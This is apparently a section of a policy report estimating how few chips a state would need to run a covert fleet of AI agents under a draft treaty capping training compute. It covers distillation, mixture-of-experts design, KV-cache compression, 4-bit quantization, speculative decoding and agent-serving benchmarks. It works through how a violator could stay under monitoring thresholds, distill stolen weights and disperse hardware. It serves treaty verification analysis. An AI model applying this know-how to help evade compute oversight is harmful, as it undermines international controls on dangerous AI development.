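Distillation reduces computation less than it reduces model size. R1 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs just 14% less arithmetic per token than R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student needs almost twice as much as R1. The 14-billion-parameter student cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 2.6 but scores about 12 points lower than R1 on GPQA Diamond.

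The memory requirement falls much further. At 16 bits, the 32-billion-parameter student takes up 64 GB and fits on one H100, while DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 split it across 16 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Distillation therefore makes the smallest useful installation far smaller. It reduces hardware needs less for a fleet that serves thousands of agents, because many agents share each copy of the weights.

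A state could also make up for a weak student by running it many times. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's score for a single attempt. But if the answers are equally long, 64 of them take about 12 times as much arithmetic as one answer from R1.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are a more recent pair. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not publish the size of either model. Human voters preferred GPT-5's answers to the mini version's only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks that distillation probably improves compute efficiency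 several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more on narrow ones. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same breadth of abilities.

### What the training costs

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as many as inference. DeepSeek's set has 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Assuming that the student processes all of them two or three times, the count is 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens:

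6 × 32 billion × 8.6 to 12.9 billion ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty that would cap post-training, the further training of an existing model, at 10²³ FLOP. Distilling the 32-billion-parameter student would use about 2% of that amount, which is also below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval and monitoring.

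The draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If those chips sustained 40% of their peak speed at 16 bits, the training would take three to five days. Creating the examples took DeepSeek about 5,000 H800-hours, or 13 days on 16 chips. A state that already had R1 could therefore create the examples and train the distilled model in under three weeks on the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

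Reinforcement learning would have taken more compute than distillation. DeepSeek ran it for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers in each, over 5 million answers in total, and got lower scores than with distillation. If an answer averages 8,000 tokens, generating the answers and training on them takes about 10²² FLOP, at least four times as much as the distillation run.

These figures exclude the compute used to train the base model that became the student. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the draft's overall limit of 10²⁴ for a training run. A state could not legally train such a base model after the agreement took effect, but anyone can download one today and keep it.

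### Buying cheaper inference with more training

Distillation belongs to a wider group of methods that spend more computation on training to save it on inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a simpler one, overtraining, in which developers give a small model far more data than would be the best use of a fixed training budget. The reason it works can be seen in a standard formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

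loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More data reduces the second term, so a model with fewer parameters can reach the same loss. But the first term depends only on the number of parameters, and if a model has so few that this term alone exceeds the target loss, no amount of data is enough. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, which observes that the trade works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

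The usual estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who compared several techniques for exchanging one for the other. As Tadepalli restates it, cutting inference compute by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If a developer made the cut by overtraining a model with a tenth of the parameters, ten times the training compute would mean 100 times as much data. A developer who had used 1 trillion tokens would need 100 trillion, which may be hard to find.

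A cap on training makes this route difficult for a treaty violator. Scher and colleagues put R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, an equally capable model that needed a tenth of the compute to run would take between 4 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, at least 40 times the draft's limit. The more realistic danger is that a state trains such a model legally before the agreement takes effect and then keeps a copy.

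Models trained with less compute can need more computation at run time to match the same score, which works against a state that can train only small models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by the others. If the less-trained models are also smaller, each token takes less computation, so total computation rises less than 14-fold. Even so, a limit on training would leave a violator with more chips to hide.

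### The Densing Law

Researchers have also tried to measure how quickly small models catch up without separating the causes. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number is the size a standard reference model would need to match the model's test scores. To find it, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the loss formula above to them. They fitted a second curve that links loss to test scores, then worked backwards from a model's scores to a size. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

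Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest available density doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew about 12× a year. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, extended the data. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that density doubled every 3.5 months from February 2023 to April 2025, or grew about 11× a year. In one of the original examples, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, released four months earlier.

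A covert fleet probably could not shrink as fast as measured density rises. The method assumes that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, however many the tested model used, so a developer can raise a model's measured density by training it on more data. Some of the trend therefore comes from overtraining, which requires more training compute. The method also extrapolates well beyond the reference models when it converts scores to sizes, and near the top of a benchmark's scale a small gain in score becomes a large gain in effective parameters.

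In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gives a comparison that implies much slower progress, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tasks. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, or 2.2× a year. The Densing Law's doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a gain of more than a thousandfold over the same period. The 2.2× figure is a lower bound, because smaller models may have reached the same level earlier, but it is still closer than the Densing Law's rate to the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices.

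Xiao and colleagues also report that distillation and pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model, usually lower a model's density. DeepSeek's results do not contradict this, because Xiao and colleagues compared compressed models with the larger originals, while DeepSeek started with small models and raised their scores without changing their size.

### How fast training itself gets cheaper

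If the compute needed to train a model to a given performance keeps falling, a fixed cap on training compute allows better models each year, and those can serve as students or teachers in distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). Scher and colleagues round it to 3 and cite it as a reason to restrict research as well as training.

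The 3× estimate is disputed as both too high and too low. In another study that Tadepalli cites, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700× of it came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The other changes account for a factor of only about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9% a year. If this is right, a state confined to small secret training runs would benefit much less from the kinds of progress seen so far than the 3× figure implies.

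Other calculations give much faster rates by tracking the fall in the least training compute used to reach a given benchmark score among models released from 2023 to 2025. The central estimates are 16× to 60× a year, but rates at individual scores range from 2× to about 30,000×. A single inefficient early model can make the later fall look very steep. Critics also say that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference.

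Distillation accounts for some of the gap. The training compute recorded for a student model normally excludes its teacher's, so DeepSeek's students appear to need very little compute for their scores. A state that already has a good teacher does need only the student's compute, so the faster rates may be the better guide for it. A state without one would also need the compute to train a teacher.

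### What small models lose

Distilled models fall furthest behind the original model on hard problems. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 13 points below R1 on MATH-500 but 51 points below it on AIME, a harder math test.

Facts are also hard to fit into a small model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that o1-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's o1, scored 63.6% to o1's 79.2% on AIME, but 7% to o1's 47% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Li argues that this kind of loss is unavoidable, since a model can work out a proof by reasoning but has to store facts such as dates, and experiments suggest that models store only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

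To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which probably makes the link between model size and score look stronger than it is. The result mainly limits the scope of the Densing Law, because most of Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks test reasoning and programming, though Li presents it as a refutation.

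A small model's missing facts are a partial obstacle for a covert fleet. A state could store reference documents on ordinary disks and have the model search them, but the retrieved text lengthens each prompt, so every agent needs more memory and the fleet needs more chips.

Long tasks are probably a bigger problem for the distilled models. DeepSeek did not report their scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and it trained them almost entirely on single exchanges. When it tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer but more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

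Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose a teacher completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and its student 98%, and that any error ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 13%. The state would need 2.8 times as many attempts with the student to finish the same number of tasks, and a way to recognise the successes. The extra attempts would cancel the 2.6-fold reduction in arithmetic from using DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student. Agents that detect and correct their own errors would narrow the gap.

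### Whether a ban on training prevents distillation

A compute threshold alone would not stop a state from distilling a model it holds, because the training takes so little computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, has a broader rule that counts the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. If Scher and colleagues' draft adopted that rule, any new student of R1 would start at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the limit of 10²⁴. But inspectors would need to find out where the training text came from, and they would not see that text if the facility were hidden.

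A state without the teacher's weights needs access to its answers. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interactions with Anthropic's Claude, about 23 times as many as in DeepSeek's set. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on that much text would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require monitoring under the draft but still within its limit on post-training. Developers can prevent this by keeping their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers, but that would not affect a state that had stolen the weights.

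Distilling from a single stolen teacher model gives a largely one-time saving in running costs. The teacher doesn't change, so repeating the process saves less each time. Further savings would have to come from better base models, new training methods or a stronger teacher.

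## Fewer active parameters and fewer bits: DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss-120b

Developers also make models cheaper to run by changing their design and how chips store them. DeepSeek and OpenAI have published enough about their open-weight models to show roughly what each change saves. A state can apply some of these changes to weights it already holds, but others require a new model.

### Mixture of experts

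A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, many small feed-forward networks (the experts) replace the single large one, and each token passes through only a few of them.

DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, describes a model with 61 layers, all but three of which have 257 experts. One is a shared expert that processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and a small component called the router selects eight of them for each token. The router compares the token's vector u with a learned vector eᵢ for each expert:

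sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The router takes the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum to get the weights gᵢ. The layer then computes

output = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

where the sum covers the eight selected experts.

Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and the experts together make up about 98% of the model's 671 billion. A token uses nine experts in each of these layers, plus the attention parameters and a few others, for a total of 37 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that is 74 billion operations per token. A dense model of equal size would need 1,342 billion, about 18 times as many.

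The saving is smaller at a fixed capability, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be more capable than V3. A fairer comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released five months before V3. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU to Llama's 88.6%, and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond to Llama's 51.1%, with an eleventh of the arithmetic per token. Some of that advantage comes from V3's training, which included distillation from R1.

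Sparse models also compare well with dense ones on a single chip. *GPT-OSS-20B*, a 2025 deployment analysis, tested OpenAI's smaller open model on one H100. The model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token. It produced more tokens per second and used less energy per token than dense models with 32 and 34 billion parameters, but it took longer to produce its first token.

During training, a router can start sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the bias goes down slightly if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. The bias affects only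 which experts are picked, and the weights gᵢ still come from the original scores. When DeepSeek serves the model to users, it also places copies of the busiest experts on extra chips and updates which experts it copies about every ten minutes.

### Why the memory does not shrink

Sparsity does not reduce the memory the weights take up, because the router may send the next token to any expert. It also makes batching less effective. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a single token uses 3% of the routed experts in a layer, but a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96% of them. The chips then read nearly all the weights on each pass, and each expert processes only about three tokens.

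An H100 takes as long to read a set of weights from memory as to do the arithmetic when it uses those weights for about 300 tokens at once. Each of V3's routed experts receives one token in 32 on average, so a batch would need about 9,600 tokens for each expert to receive 300. DeepSeek reports that its experts usually handled no more than 256 tokens at a time during decode, and that memory access was still the bottleneck.

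An efficient installation is therefore large. DeepSeek's smallest unit for decode had 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer, and its smallest unit for prefill had 32. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 on 16 chips show that a state can run V3 on far fewer, but each chip would then produce less. The dense 70-billion-parameter model in the first section ran efficiently on scattered groups of eight chips. With a large sparse model, a state must either keep hundreds of chips on a fast network in one place or lose some efficiency by dispersing them.

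### Latent attention and the KV cache

Attention has many heads, each of which looks for a different kind of connection between tokens. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value for each head:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token at 16 bits, or 42 GB for one text of 128,000 tokens. A single agent on a long task could fill more than half of an H100's memory.

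V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, so ordinary attention would store 65,536 bytes per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into one short vector. Each layer reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 512 and stores those, along with 64 numbers that encode the token's position. When a later token needs the keys and values, the model reconstructs them from the 512. The 576 stored numbers take up 1,152 bytes, a 57-fold reduction according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

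Most recent models already save memory by having several attention heads share a key and value, so DeepSeek-V3's practical advantage over them is smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts V3's cache at 70 KB per token over all its layers, about a seventh of the 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. An agent with 128,000 tokens of text would need 9 GB of cache on V3.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash

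V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two models. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

Both models shorten the stored text itself, and most of their layers alternate between two methods. The first method merges every four tokens into a single cache entry, scores the entries for relevance, and lets each new token attend only to the highest-scoring ones. For a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries. The second merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough that each new token can attend to all of them. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

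On a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model. On short texts it probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, since it uses a third more parameters per token. The saving therefore matters most for agents, which accumulate long records of their work.

In September 2026, a few months after V4, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and uses 16 billion for each token it generates but only 8 billion for most prompt tokens, because those pass through only the first half of the layers. DeepSeek (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives the size of its cache as 890 bytes per token, and the design explains how it gets so low. Only four of the 40 layers create long-term cache entries, and the others reuse them or look only at recent tokens. Three of the four store one entry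 for every two tokens and the last stores one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. At roughly 4 bits per number, each entry takes up 288 bytes, plus 68 bytes for the key that the model uses to search the cache:

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes

One million tokens fit in 0.9 GB, compared with 328 GB for Llama 3 70B.

DeepSeek reports that, before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4 Pro at reasoning, programming and factual knowledge while using a third as many parameters per generated token. The factual result is notable because V4 Flash had scored only 34% on a test of obscure facts, compared with V4 Pro's 58%, although the two were almost level in a mathematics competition. V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The tables can be kept in a server's ordinary memory, so they take up little space on the AI chips. This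 design could make missing facts less of an obstacle for a covert fleet. But DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. The usual 4-bit format has the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

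A model's weights do not naturally fall in that range, so each group of weights shares a scale factor by which the chip multiplies the stored values. In MXFP4, a widely used standard, each block of 32 weights has one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two. MXFP4 therefore uses 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70 and the scale is 0.125. The available values are then 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75. A weight of 0.70 rounds to 0.75, 0.30 rounds to 0.25, and 0.02 rounds to 0. If the same block also contains a weight of 11, the scale has to rise to 2, and the smallest available value above zero becomes 1. The weight of 0.30 then rounds to 0 as well. Small blocks limit this loss of precision, because an unusually large weight affects only the other 31 weights in its block.

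The table gives the memory that the weights take up, and the number of 80 GB chips needed just to hold them.

| Bits per weight | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | Chips | gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 | 234 GB | 3 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 9 | 117 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 | 58 GB | 1 |
| 4.25 (MXFP4) | 356 GB | 5 | 62 GB | 1 |

Using fewer bits also speeds up decode, because the chip reads less data for each token. The effect on arithmetic depends on the chip. An H100 does arithmetic twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 but has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers, so V4's 4-bit weights must be converted to 8 bits before the chip multiplies them. On a fixed stock of H100s, quantization can therefore cut weight memory almost fourfold but arithmetic time only by half.

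### What rounding costs in quality

Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic reduces accuracy very little. DeepSeek trained two models smaller than V3 with 8-bit arithmetic on about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

At 4 bits, models work better if the rounding is part of their training. In quantization-aware training, the training program keeps a precise copy of each weight but rounds it before every calculation, so the model learns weights that work well after rounding. DeepSeek did this for V4's experts during post-training, and for the cache of V4.1-Flash, where it reports that quality fell only marginally. It kept the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because that part was too sensitive to 4-bit rounding.

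*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) tested a harder case, in which most of the training itself takes place at 4 bits. The researchers trained a model with gpt-oss-20b's design, and its prediction error ended 0.4% above that of the 16-bit version. They halved the gap by stopping weights from flipping between neighbouring 4-bit values. The 4-bit run then needed 5% more training steps than the 16-bit run to reach the same target. Prediction error may not reveal a loss of reliability on long tasks.

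Going from 4 bits per weight to 1 would reduce memory by only another factor of four, and the loss of knowledge would probably become serious before that. The experiments that Li cites suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. If so, a model that uses its full capacity must lose some facts once each parameter has fewer bits than that.

### A capable model on one chip

OpenAI combined sparsity and 4-bit weights in gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, activating four of the 128 experts in each layer. The experts' 114.7 billion parameters take up 61 GB in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The remaining 2.1 billion take up about 4 GB at 16 bits, so the whole model occupies 65 GB and fits on one 80 GB chip.

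That leaves about 15 GB for users' caches. Half of the model's 36 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, so the cache grows by 37 KB per token if the chip stores it at 16 bits. One H100 would have room for about 90 users with 4,096-token prompts, while two chips running the dense 70-billion-parameter model in the first section had room for 14. For agents with 131,000 tokens of text each, one H100 would have room for three.

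gpt-oss-120b's scores are close to those of R1, which came out seven months earlier. At its medium reasoning setting, it scored 73.1% on GPQA Diamond and 80.4% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 71.5% and 79.8%. It uses a seventh as many parameters per token as R1 and needs one chip, while DeepSeek's instructions for R1 specified 16. The saving per answer would be smaller if gpt-oss-120b writes more tokens than R1 to reach the same score. The loss of quality from the 4-bit format can't be measured because OpenAI did not release a 16-bit version for comparison.

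### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a small component drafts tokens for the main model to check, speeds up a model without changing its weights. Decoding leaves the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle, so checking several tokens can take little longer than generating one. The serving program keeps only the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, so output quality stays the same.

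If each drafted token passes with probability a, and the drafter proposes k of them, the average yield is

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

V3 drafts one extra token and accepts it 85 to 90% of the time. The formula gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, and DeepSeek measured a speed 1.8 times that without drafting. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 85%, the model would produce 4.2 tokens per pass, but at that rate drafting more tokens could never raise the figure above 6.7.

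Drafting tokens helps a busy fleet less than it helps a single user, because when many users share a chip, each rejected draft wastes computation that someone else could have used. V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens, but its scheduler sets how many to check based on the current load. DeepSeek first trained the drafting component with the main model frozen, and a state with stolen weights could do the same.

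### Serving gains on existing chips

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. When the two phases share chips, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. Separating them lets an operator choose the number of chips and the batch size to suit each phase.

Separation also makes it easier to use chips with little arithmetic power for decode. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has only 15% of the H800's 8-bit speed. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an account of running R1 at the Chinese company Ant Group, reports 5,700 output tokens per second for each H20 node. That is 39% of what DeepSeek reported for an H800 node, though the workloads were not identical. As with the H100 NVL, a count of H100-equivalents would therefore underrate H20s, by more than half in this case, at least for decode.

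Faster low-level programs also lower the cost of running a model. For V4, DeepSeek merged the experts' arithmetic with the data transfers between chips, so that the chips compute while they communicate. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong existing programs, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek has published the Nvidia version. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that two open-source serving programs supported V4 Pro on Nvidia chips as soon as the model came out. A covert operator could therefore download much of the software it needed instead of writing it.

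### How few chips served DeepSeek's users

DeepSeek published figures for its V3 and R1 services covering the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. The company Atlas Cloud has reproduced them.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average nodes in use (eight H800s each) | 226.75 |
| Peak nodes in use | 278 |
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens already in the cache | 342 billion (56%) |
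| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Output speed for each user | 20–22 tokens per second |
| Input per prefill node | 73,700 tokens per second |
| Output per decode node | 14,800 tokens per second |

The average comes to 1,814 chips for DeepSeek's entire service, which had users around the world when R1 was among the best reasoning models available. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw at most about 1.3 megawatts. The service was so small that it was close to the lower limit of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale deployment.

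The service produced an average of 1.94 million output tokens per second. At 21 tokens per second for each answer, it was generating about 93,000 answers at any moment, or 51 per chip, counting the chips that handled prefill. At that number per chip, 10,000 agents would need about 200 chips.

Agents would need more chips than this if each had to work faster than 21 tokens per second or keep much more text in memory than the average of about 5,000 tokens per text in DeepSeek's cache. But DeepSeek's software left much of the hardware's capacity unused. A decode node produced 1,850 tokens per second per chip, about 7% of what an H800's 8-bit arithmetic would allow for a model with 37 billion active parameters. Limited memory bandwidth would keep a real system well below that limit, but there was more room for improvement than in the dense example.

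### Gains that run out and gains that compound

| Change | Measured gain | Possible with existing weights? | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 4 bits per weight | Up to 4× less weight memory | Yes | Little below 4 bits |
| Speculative decoding | 1.8× speed for V3 | Yes, with some extra training | Limited by how many drafts pass |
| Merged computation and communication | 1.5–1.73× speed | Yes | Limited by the chip |
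| Sparser models | Total parameters per active one up from 11 (V2) to 33 (V4 Pro) | No | Has kept growing |
| Smaller KV cache | 437× since DeepSeek's first model | Only in part | Has kept growing, but matters less |

A state that holds one fixed set of weights is mostly limited to the methods in the first three rows. Their savings don't simply multiply, since several relieve the same shortage of memory bandwidth. The developer may also have used them already. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, so storing V3 in 4 bits would save a factor of two, not four. V4's experts and gpt-oss-120b already use 4-bit weights, so a thief would gain very little from quantization.

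Design improvements can continue for years, as DeepSeek's cache shows. It shrank from 389 KB per token in the company's first model, in early 2024, to 0.89 KB in September 2026, a reduction of about 10× a year. Lower precision accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and a series of new designs accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 120. Some of the later reductions do not require a new model. For example, DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache during post-training.

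The number of chips needed falls much more slowly than the size of the cache. If caches filled 90% of a fleet's memory, making them ten times smaller would reduce the memory needed to 19% of the original amount. Another tenfold cut would reduce it only to 11% of the original, because the weights would already take up most of the remaining memory. V4.1-Flash is already close to the point where a smaller cache would free few chips.

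The number of active parameters matters more, because it determines how much arithmetic each token takes. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash, before post-training, beat V3.2 on most benchmarks with 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion. V4.1-Flash then matched V4 Pro with 16 billion instead of 49 billion. Each step cut the arithmetic per token about threefold, and the releases were only months apart, which is faster than the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. However, DeepSeek was comparing its own models and chose the tests.

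These gains require new base models, which take a lot of computation to train. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V4.1-Flash about 4.3 × 10²⁴, both above the limit of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. But if the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by 3× a year, then after about ten months a model equivalent to V4 Flash could be trained within the limit.

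## More agents per megawatt: three generations of Nvidia systems

Newer chips can shrink a covert fleet even if the model stays the same. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, the B300 and the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips. Vera Rubin is the newest generation. From Hopper to Blackwell, the number of agents a chip can serve rose much more than its arithmetic speed.

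### How AA-AgentPerf counts agents

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a hardware benchmark in June 2026 that measures how many agents a system can serve at once. Artificial Analysis recorded AI agents fixing problems in public code repositories and replays these sessions on the hardware being tested. A session has up to 200 turns. Each request contains 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, because the agent's earlier work and tool output accumulate in the prompt. Most answers are short, such as a tool call or an edit. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the simulated agents pause after each tool call, typically for about a second.

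At launch, the benchmark had three service tiers for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. At least three-quarters of requests had to reach the tier's speed, and 95% had to produce their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. To find a system's limit, the test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then kept halving the gap between the highest number that had passed and the lowest that had failed. If a system passed with 8 agents and failed with 16, the next run would use 12.

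Operators may reuse caches, draft tokens speculatively, and separate prefill from decode, as they would in a real service. Artificial Analysis checks accuracy so that nobody can gain capacity by degrading the answers. The main result at launch was agents per megawatt, where the power figure includes only the measured power of the AI chips and their memory. A real facility also needs power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

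### H200 and GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro

Nvidia said in its launch announcement that the GB300 NVL72 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. This is about 50% more than the 61,400 that Nvidia gives in a technical post, at 30 tokens per second.

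Both figures describe the June 2026 results, but Artificial Analysis lists no tier of 30 tokens per second. NVIDIA's post has tiers of 30, 100 and 300, which may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. The lower figure is for the higher speed, as expected. Artificial Analysis has since stopped displaying agent counts. In November 2026, its live leaderboard plotted total throughput per megawatt against speed for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

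NVIDIA's post is more useful for estimating a covert fleet because it also gives agents per chip. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

| At 30 tokens per second | H200 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 |
| Power per chip | 540 W | 940 W |
| Chips for 10,000 agents | 7,100 | 174 |
| Chip power for 10,000 agents | 3.8 MW | 0.16 MW |

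The ratio is 24 per megawatt but 41 per chip, because each GB300 chip draws more power than an H200 chip. By these figures, three racks could replace about 890 eight-chip H200 servers.

Some of that gap comes from tuning. Nvidia supplied the settings for the B300 and GB300. Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and AMD's MI355X itself, and warns that those two may have more room for improvement. The MI355X shows how much tuning can matter. Callahan puts it at 3,551 agents per megawatt, a 26th of the GB300's figure at the same speed. Two months later, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a set of SemiAnalysis tests that replays recorded coding sessions, found the MI355X close to Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on the same model.

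The H200's 1.4 agents per chip also looks low compared with DeepSeek's own service in early 2025, which ran about 51 answers at a time on each H800, another Hopper chip. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek was serving a model less than half the size of V4 Pro, with much shorter texts. But DeepSeek also spread the model over hundreds of chips using software written for them, and a covert operator could do the same.

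### Where the gain comes from

Memory is a large part of the explanation. V4 Pro's weights take up about 850 GB at 4.25 bits each. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H200 has 141 GB of memory and a B300, which uses the same kind of chip as the GB300, has 268 GB of usable memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the weights leave 35 GB per chip for the agents' caches. If 72 GB300 chips share one copy of the weights, each has 256 GB left. The GB300 therefore has 1.9 times the H200's memory but 7 times the room for caches. Operators usually keep several copies in a rack, but even with one copy per 32 chips, each chip would have about 240 GB free.

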